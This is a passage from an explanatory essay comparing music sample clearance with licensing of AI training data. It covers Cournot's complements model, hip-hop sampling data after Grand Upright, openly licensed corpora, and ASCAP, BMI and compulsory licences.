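Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out private deals and leans towards large, American and English-language ones. Smith mentions reports of hundreds of deals in two years, so the 73 deals listed are probably a small fraction of the market. The list ends before Universal and Warner settled with Udio and Suno. The list is good evidence that outsiders can rarely find out what a developer paid, but it can't show a typical price or the proportion of all deals that pay creators.

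### Step by step against sample clearance

A sampler starts by tracing the owners of one song, but a developer starts with a company that controls many works, because a single work adds too little to a model to be worth a negotiation. The company may then choose the works, as Warner did for Suno. This arrangement saves the developer a lot of searching but leaves out owners who have only a few works to sell.

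In sample clearance the artist makes the main promise, but in a training licence the owner does. The Terms.Law memo advises developers to insist that the seller guarantee it has the right to license the data. A record company could find that guarantee awkward to give because old sample clearances often covered only certain uses, as De La Soul found. A label that licenses a record full of samples for training may therefore be selling a permission it never obtained from the samples' owners.

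Many developers, like many early samplers, have sought a license only after using the work. Universal and Warner sued Udio before licensing their music to it, and Warner did the same with Suno. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* also ended its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, according to Tobitt. Asking late usually weakens a sampler's bargaining position, but by the time Warner signed, Suno had a large and growing business that Warner could share in. A small developer that asked for a license before training would have had less to offer.

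Owners also have much more trouble finding out whether someone used their work, because nobody can listen to v6 and hear which recordings Suno used to train it. Sony's lawsuit against Udio is more than two years old, and the two sides have hired a neutral statistician to help choose a representative sample of Udio's prompt and output logs. A judge has given Udio until 18 December 2026 to hand them over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). Even those logs will only show what users asked for and what Udio produced, not what the model was trained on.

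Musicians may not find out whether their recordings were used for training, even when the labels have licensed them. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents session players, sued Universal and Warner over their deals with Udio and Suno. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*, the union alleges that the labels licensed large parts of their catalogues for past and future training but refused to tell it which recordings were included. The union wants a court to order the labels to disclose the list, because its members have no other way of knowing whether they are owed anything.

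## Why combining owners cheapens samples but can raise the price of training data

Universal could license many recordings and their songs to Udio in one deal, while a sampler usually bargains with each owner separately. Whether selling rights together lowers the price depends on how the buyer would use them. Two rights are complements if the buyer needs both, as a musician needs both the recording and composition rights to use a sample. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as when a producer is choosing between two similar drum breaks. Owners who set prices together usually charge less than they would separately if their rights are complements, and more if they are substitutes.

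### The rights in a finished track

Once a producer has built a track around a sample, all the rights in that sample are complements, because every owner has to agree.

Suppose twelve musicians would sample a certain song if it were free, and one drops out for each $1,000 added to the total price. Seven would pay $5,000, and nobody would pay $12,000. Economists write this as Q = a − P, where Q is the number of licences sold, P is the total price in thousands of dollars and a is 12.

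A company that owned all the rights would earn the most by charging $6,000. It would sell six licences and take in $36,000.

Suppose a label owns the recording and a publisher owns the composition. They could charge $3,000 each and split the same $36,000. But if the label raises its price to $4,000, the total becomes $7,000 and five musicians buy instead of six. The label's income rises from $18,000 to $20,000, while the publisher's falls from $18,000 to $15,000. The label keeps the whole price increase, but the publisher bears part of the lost revenue from the sixth sale. The publisher has the same reason to raise its own price. Once both charge $4,000, neither gains by raising its price further.

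The general result takes two steps. An owner who charges p earns p × (a − P). A small increase in p brings in a little more on each of the a − P licences sold but loses some sales, each worth p, so the owner stops where p = a − P. If n owners all do this, P is np, so p = a − np, which gives:

p = a / (n + 1)

| Owners | Price each | Total price | Licences sold | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
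| 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 4 | $32,000 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 |

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published this result in 1838, using the example of separate sellers of copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass. With five owners, each charges a third of what a single owner would, but the musician pays two thirds more in total. If the owners combined, they would earn more and musicians would pay less.

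Fowlkes gives some support for this, advising musicians that an owner of both copyrights will probably accept a lower "all-in" price. He offers no figures, though, and part of the saving may come from negotiating only once. Real owners also negotiate their prices rather than just setting them, as Cournot's sellers do.

Each additional owner also makes it more likely that somebody will refuse or be impossible to find. If owners turn down one request in ten, roughly the rate Mannis-Gardner reported for the pandemic, and each decides independently, a musician who needs ten permissions has a 35 percent chance of getting them all. Willey (2014) points out in *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* that one missing permission may waste the fees already spent on the others.

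### Two albums at later prices

Royalty stacking is the build-up of charges when one product needs licences from several owners who price separately. In the best-known estimates of it, McLeod and colleagues estimated what it would cost, at prices of about 2011, to license the samples on the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* and Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet*. They worked "song by song, sample by sample", McLeod said in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*.

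Willey puts the resulting loss at $7.87 per copy of *Paul's Boutique* and $4.47 per copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*. Menell gives total losses of $19.8 million for the first album, on estimated sales of 2.5 million copies, and about $6.8 million for the second, on 1.5 million. ACC Docket's *Music Sampling* puts the second loss at only $5 million, which would fit sales of about 1.1 million. With a loss on every copy, higher sales would have increased the total loss.

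The estimates assume that the groups pay for their licences before release, that every owner agrees, and that finding the owners and bargaining with them costs nothing. Menell objects that some owners would probably have refused and that the negotiations would have been expensive, so he thinks the true cost would be much higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Beastie Boys’ sampling in ‘Paul’s Boutique’ again in spotlight* (2012) reports that McLeod himself called the estimates "extremely conservative".

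The calculation may also overstate the losses because it applies typical prices to each sample, regardless of how many other owners must be paid. In Cournot's model, each owner charges less as the number of owners grows, so the total approaches the most that any buyer would pay but never exceeds it. An owner who knew that an album could not earn enough to pay for its licences would have to accept less or earn nothing. No label would knowingly have released *Paul's Boutique* at a loss of $19.8 million, so the figure is better evidence that the album could not have been made in that form than of how much owners would have collected.

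Ordinary fees for many samples could add up to such a loss. *Paul's Boutique* reportedly contains at least 125 samples. To lose $7.87 a copy, the Beastie Boys would have had to owe at least that much in licence fees, or about 6 cents per sample. McLeod and DiCola's price table lists 5 cents a copy for the recording right alone when a medium-profile work is used extensively.

The composition right can cause trouble with only three samples. If each sample's publisher wants 40 percent of the new song, their demands total 120 percent. At least one publisher must accept less, or the musician must drop a sample.

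However, these estimates don't test Cournot's result. The Beastie Boys reportedly spent about $250,000 on clearances in 1989. If that covered all 125 samples, they paid about $2,000 per sample, or a total of about 10 cents for each of 2.5 million copies. The later calculation puts the cost of the same samples at $7.87 or more per copy, so the increase must come mainly from higher prices per sample.

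### Samples inside samples

A sampled record may itself contain samples. Jay-Z used less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice on "Takeover". According to Willey, Jay-Z also had to license everything KRS-One's song had sampled, although none of it could be heard in the new track. Alan Lomax, who collected folk songs during the Depression, received a songwriting credit on "Takeover" as a result.

In the Cournot example, a musician who samples a song with two owners pays $8,000. If that song contains an older sample with three more owners, the musician pays $10,000 for the same two seconds, and only two musicians are still willing to pay. Anyone who later samples "Takeover" may have to deal with Jay-Z's label and publisher, the owners Jay-Z licensed from, and the owners of anything those people had sampled. Willey expects these chains of samples to lengthen until parts of recorded music become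 unusable because nobody can work out who owns them.

### Why most works in a training corpus are substitutes

An AI developer can usually leave out a work whose owner asks too much, because a large corpus contains many others like it. To see how this affects the price, suppose a corpus of N equally useful works is worth k·ln N to a developer, where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets the scale in dollars. Each doubling then adds the same value, so the second million works add only as much value as the second thousand. Removing one work from a large corpus lowers its value to the developer by about k/N.

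If k is $100 million and N is 10 million, both invented figures, the whole corpus is worth about $1.6 billion, but any one work adds only about $10. A developer will do without an owner who asks for $11. Even a free licence isn't worth pursuing if finding the owner costs more than $10. If the developer pays all 10 million owners $10 each, it spends $100 million and keeps about 94 percent of the corpus's value.

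In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that AI agents negotiate licences for creators. They list the "marginal value problem" first among the criticisms they expect. Agents could make a $10 licence much cheaper to negotiate but wouldn't make the work worth more than $10.

Owners can ask for more if they withdraw their works together. If they withdraw 30 percent of the works, the developer loses k·ln(10/7), or about 0.36k. Negotiating separately, they could have claimed only 0.30k in total. The difference arises because each withdrawal leaves fewer similar works to replace the next one, so losing the first work costs the developer $10 and losing the three-millionth costs about $14.

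| Share of works withdrawn together | Most the owners could claim separately | Most they could claim together | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $10.5 million | 5% |
| 30% | $30 million | $35.7 million | 19% |
| 60% | $60 million | $91.6 million | 53% |
| 90% | $90 million | $230.3 million | 156% |

These are upper limits, and a developer would try to bargain them down. A group with a tenth of the works gains very little by combining. A group's share must also be measured against everything the developer could use, including free material, so a society that represented every novelist might still control only a small part of the useful text. *The Economics of AI Training Data* describes public datasets such as Common Crawl as substitutes that hold down the price of commercial data.

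The owners must also be able to withhold their works. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even publishers may have little bargaining power if developers can do without licences, and that measuring a work's value better would not fix this. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, for example, a developer could buy and scan the books of every author who joined a boycott.

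### Two other models of the same market

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, also find that owners can gain by combining, but they base their argument on what a model produces. They represent each work as a point in space. In their simplest example, a model can produce anything that lies between the works in its corpus. They propose that an output should count as infringing a work if the model could not have produced that output without the work in its corpus.

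Suppose a corpus contains two crime novelists with very similar styles. If the developer removes one, the model can still write in that style by drawing on the other, so neither novelist has a claim alone. The model may lose the style if the developer removes both, so the novelists have a claim as a group. Liang and Lu suggest that a group licence could therefore cost more than separate ones. They also conjecture that a group of limited size stops mattering as the corpus grows, which fits the small gain for a group with a tenth of the works.

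Liang and Lu's proposed rule isn't current law, and it doesn't make every work replaceable. If new works rarely differ much from old ones, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero. If major breakthroughs keep appearing, some outputs will always depend on one of them. They suggest that genre fiction may be closer to the first case and avant-garde art to the second, but they haven't measured either.

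In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for low pay. In their model, a single AI company sets a price for each creator's work, and the creators then decide how much effort to make. Because the prices are low, they make too little. Dai and colleagues blame the company's power as the only buyer. They find that overlap between works does not by itself make the problem worse, but does affect who suffers most.

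The most original creators put in about half the effort that would be best for society. In a very large market of similar creators, each puts in about 79 percent of that ideal. Original creators don't necessarily earn less than conventional ones, but the market falls further short of rewarding them properly. Dai and colleagues want an intermediary to bargain for all creators at once. They assume that it knows what everyone contributes and has no interests of its own, which would be hard to arrange. If they are right about the cause, more competition between AI companies should also help creators.

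### Measured evidence on the value of data

Experiments with language models support the assumption that extra data brings diminishing returns. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data*, performance typically improves as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. If a model's avoidable error follows this pattern, doubling the data cuts that error by about 19 percent with an exponent of 0.3 and about 29 percent with an exponent of 0.5.

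The gain from combining also appears with a power law instead of a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.3, removing 1 percent of the data raises the avoidable error by about 0.3 percent. Thirty such losses, each measured against the full corpus, add up to about 9 percent, but removing 30 percent of the data at once raises the error by about 11 percent.

These experiments measure the effect of having more or less text, not the contribution of a particular book. They also provide little evidence about training on more than roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about the amount of public text on the internet. And they don't show how a drop in error affects a developer's income. To measure that, researchers would need to know what each company trained on, how well its models performed and how much they earned, and companies don't publish all of this.

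The direct way to value one work is to retrain the model without it, but Liang and Lu note that this is usually too expensive. Researchers can estimate the effect with cheaper methods, and they can also compare different companies' models. If a model trained without a novel imitates it as well as a model trained on it, the novel probably wasn't essential.

Prices give some indirect evidence that data sells for more when it is harder to replace. Independent labels have licensed tracks to European music-generation companies for between €0.30 and €2 each. In 2024 the health-data company Tempus made a deal worth $200 million over three years for anonymised patient and genetic records. A developer can find another pop song much more easily than another large set of medical records. But medical records also cost more to collect and prepare, so replaceability doesn't explain the whole price difference.

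### Where the contrast breaks down

Two archives are complements when each makes the other more useful. A unique archive is hard to replace, but it isn't necessarily a complement to other data. If one hospital group holds X-rays and another company holds the matching diagnoses, a developer building a diagnostic model needs both. The two owners could overcharge for the same reason as a label and a publisher, and the developer would do better if they sold the data together.

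Large music catalogues can be complements or substitutes, depending on the product. If a service offers remixes of every major star, a missing catalogue makes the rest less valuable. A developer that only wants a model to write convincing pop songs may need only one large catalogue and some smaller ones. Suno's v6 is a partial test of this. If Suno trained it without music from Universal or Sony, which both companies dispute, neither catalogue was essential.

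Samples can also be substitutes. Before a producer starts work, thousands of drum breaks might do, and an owner who asks too much will lose the sale to another owner. A break becomes hard to replace only once the producer has built a track around it. Combining owners makes sampling cheaper when they share rights in the same track, but it makes sampling more expensive if owners of competing songs use it to agree on a common price.

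In a training corpus, a song's recording and composition are complements, but whole songs are substitutes for one another. Suppose a song adds $10 to the value of a model, and its label and publisher each ask for $6. The developer leaves the song out, and neither owner earns anything. A company that controlled both rights could ask for $9 and make the sale. If the same company controlled 60 percent of all songs, it could also threaten to withdraw them together and demand more than the sum of what each adds on its own. A licence that covers both rights in a large catalogue could therefore lower or raise the price of training on music, depending on how much other music the developer could use instead.

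## What musicians and AI developers do instead of paying

An owner who charges more for a licence than the buyer's cheapest good alternative would cost will usually lose the sale. Instead of licensing samples, musicians have re-recorded old passages, used fewer samples, hidden the ones they used, or bought sounds that come with permission. AI developers can train on free text, buy and scan books, or have new material written.

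### Replaying the passage

Hip-hop musicians replayed older songs before they had digital samplers. On "Rapper's Delight" (1979), a live band repeated the groove of Chic's "Good Times" for nearly fifteen minutes. The band used Chic's composition without needing their recording. After a legal dispute, members of Chic received songwriting credit, as McLeish (2020) recounts in *All Samples Cleared!*, a study of hip-hop after *Grand Upright*.

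Interpolation requires the publisher's permission but not the label's, so the option to interpolate can shift income from the label to the publisher. In the earlier example, a label and a publisher each charged $4,000 for their rights in a song, and four musicians paid. Suppose musicians can hire players to re-create the recording equally well for $2,000. The label then can't charge more than $2,000, and the publisher earns the most by raising its price to $5,000. The total price falls from $8,000 to $7,000, and five musicians pay. The label's income drops from $16,000 to $10,000, while the publisher's rises from $16,000 to $25,000.

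The label can charge more for a sample if a re-creation would sound worse than the original. Public Enemy's producer Hank Shocklee said that a guitar taken from a record comes with the compression and equalisation of the original recording, while a newly played guitar "hits more like a pillow than a piece of wood".

Some producers came to prefer replaying anyway. Dr. Dre liked that it let him control each instrument separately. On "Let Me Ride" he both sampled Parliament's "Mothership Connection" and had its chorus re-sung. The Beastie Boys played most of the backing for their 1992 album *Check Your Head* on traditional instruments. Their keyboard player, Money Mark, told McLeod and colleagues he had heard that the group's accountant warned the group it couldn't make money with so many samples.

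### Fewer samples per song

To find out how widely sampling changed, McLeish chose 307 hip-hop songs from Billboard's pop, R&B and rap charts for 1988 to 1993, or about 50 a year. Amanda Sewell's earlier research had covered five groups: Salt-N-Pepa and four acts famous for dense sampling (De La Soul, Public Enemy, A Tribe Called Quest and the Beastie Boys). McLeish included these groups where they charted, along with pop rappers such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice. She identified the samples by ear and with WhoSampled, a website where listeners post the sources of songs.

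| Year | Samples per song, charting songs | Samples per song, Sewell's five groups | Charting songs with no samples | Charting songs with an interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.22 | 1.7 | 15% | 45% |
| 1989 | 3.88 | 4.1 | 11% | 39% |
| 1990 | 4.45 | 4.0 | 11% | 38% |
| 1991 | 4.31 | 2.7 | 10% | 43% |
| 1992 | 3.16 | 2.5 | 14% | 38% |
| 1993 | 2.54 | 1.9 | 6% | 60% |

Both sets of averages rise and then fall, but they are not directly comparable because Sewell counted several samples layered into one groove as a single sample.

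The number of samples fell most among the songs that had used the most. Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988) has at least 23 identifiable samples, but no song in the 1993 group has more than seven. Pop rap changed less because it had never used many samples. "Parents Just Don't Understand", a 1988 hit for DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince, has two, and their 1993 single "I'm Looking for the One" has one.

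Producers cut back mostly on two kinds of sample: short sounds laid over the groove, such as horn stabs and shouts, and spoken or sung words used only once. McLeish's percentages imply that these account for about four fifths of the fall in sampling between 1990 and 1993. The short sounds alone fell from about 1.15 per song to 0.19. A horn stab needs its own licence even if it lasts half a second, whereas a producer can clear one line of a chorus and use it throughout a song.

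In a later article, *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, McLeish (2023) argues that producers wanted more value from each licence, so they favoured recognisable loops with the whole band playing. Such loops rose from 22 to 30 percent of all samples between 1990 and 1993, but fell from about 0.96 to 0.77 per song. Their share grew mainly because producers cut other samples more. McLeish didn't measure how many seconds each sample lasted, so we can't tell from her figures whether samples got longer.

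### Did the 1991 ruling cause the fall?

Judge Duffy decided *Grand Upright* on 17 December 1991, too late to affect the songs that charted that year. Their average was only 3 percent lower than in 1990. The 1992 average was 27 percent lower than in 1991, about what one would expect if the ruling made labels more cautious.

Sewell's figures fit less well, because her groups' average had already dropped from 4.0 to 2.7 in 1991. An average for five groups depends heavily on which of them released an album that year. But Chuck D also said that Public Enemy had to change their style "by 1991" because defending a claim cost too much. Settlements and demands for payment may have affected the heaviest samplers before the ruling did.

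Fashion was also changing, as many producers imitated the smoother, slower sound of Dr. Dre's *The Chronic*, released in December 1992. The share of songs with an interpolation was lower in 1992 than in 1988, and it jumped to 60 percent only in 1993, after the album came out. If the ruling had simply pushed producers from sampling to replaying, some of that increase should have appeared in 1992.

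McLeish is confident that the ruling played an important part but says correlation doesn't prove it was the only cause. Her study has no comparison group of similar musicians whom the ruling didn't affect. In *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, Watson (2024) used a separate dataset to estimate the effect of court decisions and found a significant fall in sampling after 1991. As in McLeish's study, songs had fewer samples, but musicians were about as likely as before to use at least one. The fall was largest for the most prominent artists, who had the most to lose from a lawsuit. Musicians also drew on a narrower range of older music.

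Together the two studies make it likely that the ruling reduced sampling, but they don't show that it caused the whole decline from 4.45 samples per song to 2.54.

### Hiding a sample or releasing it anyway

Chuck D told McLeod and colleagues that Public Enemy altered sounds partly to disguise them, but mainly to make something new. An unrecognisable sample may not infringe in California or the EU, but under the *Bridgeport* rule, disguising a sample only makes its owner less likely to notice it.

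Musicians can rely less on disguising their samples than they once could. WhoSampled has more than 20,000 contributors, many of whom enjoy tracing obscure samples. Of the roughly 1,000 samples McLeish counted, fewer than ten had sources she could not identify. But she could count only the samples that she or other listeners had noticed, so her count may leave out the best disguised ones.

Gregg Gillis, who performs as Girl Talk, took the opposite approach. His 2010 album *All Day* combines recognisable pieces of 374 songs, none of which he licensed. He says his work is fair use. Many music platforms refused to carry the album, but none of the sampled artists had sued him when TorrentFreak published *Getting Sampled by Girl Talk Boosts Sales, Research Finds*.

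That report concerned a study by Mike Schuster, a patent attorney, who compared sales of the sampled songs in the year before and the year after *All Day* came out. The songs sold better afterwards. Schuster reported a statistical significance of 92.5 percent, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7.5 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent. The increase didn't seem to depend on the sample's length or the song's earlier success.

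The study covers one unusual album, whose fans could recognise dozens of old hits in a few minutes and look them up. It compares two years, so it can't separate the album's effect from everything else that changed between them. Even if the album raised sales, an owner could still object that Gillis should have paid for a licence.

Later studies give stronger evidence that sampling helps the older song. *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (Schuster, Mitchell and Brown, 2018) looked at 450 hits from 2006 to 2015 that contained samples. Sales of the older songs rose, especially when the new song used the sample throughout. The average gain was about $1,264 over 20 weeks, less than the $2,000 to $10,000 that Fowlkes gives as the price of a recording right. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Fair Use* (Asay, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that being sampled raised a song's streaming by 48.4 percent,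 though that is worth little if hardly anyone was streaming the song.

Sampling can also hurt the original song's reputation. *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect* (Bedi and Schuster, 2023) found in experiments that people who learned a new song was poorly received thought less of the song it sampled. An owner therefore has some reason to refuse to license a sample for a bad record, even if the record will bring publicity.

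Schuster, Mitchell and Brown suggest that owners should offer some samples for free. This makes sense when the musician couldn't have paid anyway, as with most of the smaller artists who contact DMG. But if a successful artist can afford $5,000, an owner who gives the sample away for $1,264 in extra sales loses most of what the artist could have paid.

### Sounds sold with permission

A producer who needs a good drum loop but not a famous one can buy a royalty-free sound pack. Services such as Splice charge a subscription, and subscribers may use the sounds they download in commercial records without paying a share of the income. The licence isn't exclusive, so another producer may release a song with the same loop. Subscribers also can't resell the isolated sounds.

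Some producers write short melodies for others to sample, in return for payment and credit. Sabbagh (2019) notes in *Envisioning a Compulsory-Licensing System for Digital Samples* that they serve musicians who struggle to find good older recordings that nobody has used. The same person usually owns both the recording and the composition of these melodies, so the buyer needs only one agreement.

Tracklib lets producers license samples from older commercial recordings, but only those whose owners have agreed terms in advance. When it opened to the public in 2018, it charged $50, $500 or $1,500 for a licence, depending on the recording, plus a share of the new song's income that increased with the length of the sample. Even the highest of those fees is less than the $1,700 that DMG charges just to clear both rights in a sample.

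Musicians can also use works whose copyright has expired. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, a study of early twentieth-century songs, found that copyright reduced a song's reuse by more than half. In the United States in 2026, copyright has expired only on recordings from 1925 or earlier, which include early jazz and blues but no funk, soul or rock.

### Training only on permitted text

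AI developers have a larger free supply, because copyright on many books has expired and some authors publish under open licences that let anyone copy their work. *The Common Pile v0.1*, released in 2025, collects 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources to test whether a developer could build a good language model from this material alone.

They trained two 7-billion-weight models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the same-size versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models date from 2023, so they were already about two years old when Comma matched them.

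Comparing models with equal budgets fairly tests the quality of free text, but not the effect of having less of it. Meta trained its later Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a model's avoidable error falls with the 0.3 power of the amount of data, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have about 83 percent more avoidable error than one trained on 15 trillion. Careful selection might close some of that gap.

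The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. A developer who wanted to train on 2 trillion tokens of German would have to repeat the collection about thirteen times. The paper also points out that it is hard to establish where web text came from. Someone may attach an open licence to an article they had no right to license.

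Permitted text is easier for developers to publish. The Pile, which included unauthorised books, drew takedown demands, while the Common Pile, built from permitted text, could be released for other researchers to study and reuse.

### Buying, commissioning and generating data

A developer who wants modern books can buy and scan them, which Judge Alsup accepted as fair use. *Training on Trial* (2026) contrasts his ruling with Judge Chhabria's, which did not depend on whether Meta had obtained the books unlawfully. A cautious developer will still buy copies, because Anthropic's settlement showed how expensive piracy can be.

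Suppose it costs $20 to buy and scan a book, and the developer sees a 5 percent chance that a higher court will later make it pay $3,100, the amount per book in the *Bartz* settlement. The expected cost is $175, of which $155 is legal risk. A training licence that costs more than $175 is worth buying only if it also brings something extra, such as a clean file. The expected cost of scanning would fall towards $20 if other courts clearly agreed with Alsup.

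Scanning works only for material sold in copies. A newspaper's paywalled archive or a company's private records are harder to get without an agreement. Developers may have taken some paywalled material anyway. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models could distinguish real passages of O'Reilly's technical books from machine-written versions. A newer model recognised the paywalled passages much more strongly than an older one. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with a similar training date to the newer one, showed little or no recognition. The difference between the newer and older models is consistent with OpenAI having trained on more non-public text over time, but it doesn't show where the text came from.

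Developers can also pay people to write new material. This is practical for a few thousand expert answers used in fine-tuning, but far too expensive for a whole training corpus. Two trillion tokens is about 1.5 trillion words, which would cost $75 billion at 5 cents a word. Commissioned text can still infringe copyright. Ross paid for 25,000 legal memos and lost in court because the writers had based the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes.

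Synthetic data, which a model generates, is much cheaper. It works best when a computer can check the answers. For instance, a model can write thousands of solutions to programming problems, and the developer can keep only those that run correctly. But a model can't reliably generate yesterday's news or a patient's test results. Owners may also object if the model that generated the data learned from their work without permission. Universal and Sony make a similar complaint about Suno's v6.

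### What nobody can replace

Musicians find it hardest to replace a particular voice or a sound that listeners already know. Kanye West's "Gold Digger" uses Ray Charles singing about a woman who gives him money, and the line wouldn't have meant the same thing from an unknown singer. The owners of Charles's recording could therefore charge for his fame. The owners of a brief horn stab had much less bargaining power, because a producer could replace it or leave it out, and by 1993 most producers did.

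Most musicians who want to stay within the law also can't make dense collages. A producer might find a replacement for any one sample in "Night of the Living Baseheads", but replacing all 23 would make a different song. Danny Rubin, who runs a clearance firm, told McLeod and colleagues that licensing a song with even two samples had become impractical. His remark is too strong for 1993, when charting songs often had two or three. When a musician gives up on a collage, the owners of all its samples lose a possible sale.

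Free text lowers the value of all other text to AI developers. In the earlier example, each doubling of a corpus added about $69 million to its value. Suppose a developer wants a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and can get 2 trillion of them free. The remaining 13 trillion would add almost three doublings, worth about $201 million, which is the most their owners could demand if they bargained together. If 4 trillion tokens were free, that limit would fall to about $132 million.

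Owners of current news, private records and other material that developers can't find elsewhere can still charge a high price. A model trained only on works whose copyrights have expired may produce good English, but it can't provide the result of last night's election. A news publisher can charge for that result only while it is hard to get elsewhere, because a developer has little reason to pay for the fact alone once many websites have reported it.

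## Blanket and compulsory music licences, and why sampling has neither

Radio stations, bars and streaming services use far more music than samplers do, but they rarely bargain with individual songwriters. Most of them rely on one of two kinds of licence that samplers don't have: a blanket licence, which covers a whole repertoire for one fee, or a compulsory licence, which owners can't refuse.

### How a blanket licence works

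Since 1897 US law has given composers the right to charge for public performances of their music, but few could enforce it alone because performances were short and thousands of businesses put them on. In 1914 Victor Herbert and a handful of other composers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to license performances and detect unlicensed ones. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979).

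Songwriters and publishers who join ASCAP authorise it to license public performances of their songs. A radio station that pays ASCAP may play any of those songs as often as it likes until the licence ends. The fee is usually a percentage of the station's revenue or a flat sum. For college stations, the 2027 rate for the repertoires of two smaller societies, SESAC and GMR, is a flat $213 per station, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

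ASCAP then divides the money using records of what its customers played, paying more for songs played more often or more prominently. Few bars keep such records, so ASCAP has to estimate what they played.

Suppose a station earns $2 million a year and pays ASCAP 2 percent of it, or $40,000. *Operational Considerations for Collective Licensing Frameworks in the Music Publishing Industry* (Kim, 2025) puts ASCAP's running costs at about 12 percent of its revenue, which leaves $35,200. If the station played 100,000 songs that year, each play earns about 35 cents. A song it played 200 times earns about $70 for its writers and publishers to share, too little to justify negotiating a separate contract.

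A society that controls most popular songs can also demand more for them. In 1940 ASCAP tried to triple its fees for radio. Broadcasters had already founded a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and for ten months in 1941 the NBC and CBS networks played no ASCAP songs. Instead they played BMI's songs, regional music and songs whose copyright had expired.

The Justice Department sued both societies in 1941, alleging that they had illegally pooled copyrights and charged arbitrary prices. ASCAP settled by accepting a consent decree, a list of restrictions that a court enforces. Since 1950 the decree has required ASCAP to license anyone who applies, and its members have remained free to license their own songs directly. If ASCAP and a customer can't agree on a fee within 60 days, the customer can ask a federal court to set one, and ASCAP has to prove that its price is reasonable. BMI has a similar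 decree.

### Why the Supreme Court let a joint price stand

In December 1969 the head of CBS's television network asked ASCAP and BMI to charge the network only for the music it used. CBS then sued them, arguing that thousands of competing composers were fixing a single price. An appeals court agreed and held that the blanket licences issued to the networks were automatically illegal.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1979 by eight votes to one. Justice Byron White thought the appeals court had taken the words "price fixing" too literally. Without a blanket licence, CBS would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 separate licences a year, and owners would have had to monitor everything it broadcast. ASCAP was also selling immediate use of millions of songs, which no single composer could offer. White called this "to some extent, a different product". The trial court had also found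 nothing to stop CBS from getting licences directly from composers.

The Court did not hold that blanket licences are always legal. It sent the case back, leaving CBS free to argue that this one did more harm than good. (The government supported the societies, and one of the lawyers on its brief was William Alsup, who decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* 46 years later.)

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because ASCAP and BMI licensed only their whole repertoires. ASCAP had turned down NBC's request for a licence to just 2,217 songs. A network paid the same whether it played a current hit in prime time or an unknown tune behind a soap opera. It therefore had no reason to look for cheaper music, and a new songwriter couldn't win business by charging less.

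Stevens was right that the licence removed price competition between songs. A broadcaster can often substitute one song for another, so selling them together can raise their price. The decree addresses this by letting a court set the fee.

### The compulsory licence for songs

Unlike ASCAP membership, the licence for cover versions is compulsory for composers. In 1909 Congress feared that one company would buy up the exclusive rights to put songs on player-piano rolls, so it let anyone make rolls of a song for 2 cents a copy once the owner had allowed a first one. Today's licence for cover versions is based on the same rule. Menell gives the example of Jimi Hendrix's "All Along the Watchtower", a cover of a Bob Dylan song. Dylan liked it so much that he began playing the song Hendrix's way.

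Officials called the Copyright Royalty Judges set the price. For discs and downloads, the 2026 rate is 13.1 cents a copy, according to Hypebot. In 2027 it rises to 13.6 cents, or 2.62 cents a minute for songs longer than five minutes. The formula, which appears in the Federal Register (2025), multiplies 12 cents by the growth in consumer prices since late 2022. The price index has risen from 298.012 to 337.511, so the new rate is:

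12 cents × 337.511 ÷ 298.012 = 13.6 cents

A band that presses 1,000 copies of a cover in 2027 will owe $136, far less than it usually costs to clear a sample.

Most labels avoid the statute's paperwork by making a deal with the publisher, but Menell notes that the official rate still limits what the publisher can charge. A label won't pay 20 cents for a right it can get for 13.6. Songwriters have long complained that the rate lags behind inflation, and they are right, since the 1909 rate of two cents would be worth roughly 70 cents today.

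### Streaming and unmatched royalties

A streaming service needs composition rights for tens of millions of songs. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 gave services a single compulsory licence that covers them all. A new body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, has administered the licence since 2021 (Priest, 2021, *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*). The services report what people played, and the collective works out which song each recording contains and pays the song's owners.

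The headline rate is a little over 15 percent of a service's revenue, minus what the service pays for performance rights. The judges will soon have to set terms for 2028 to 2032, and Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google have filed their proposals, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026).

The law makes the services pay the collective's running costs. Kim reports a cost ratio of under 5 percent, compared with 12 percent at ASCAP and 15 percent at BMI.

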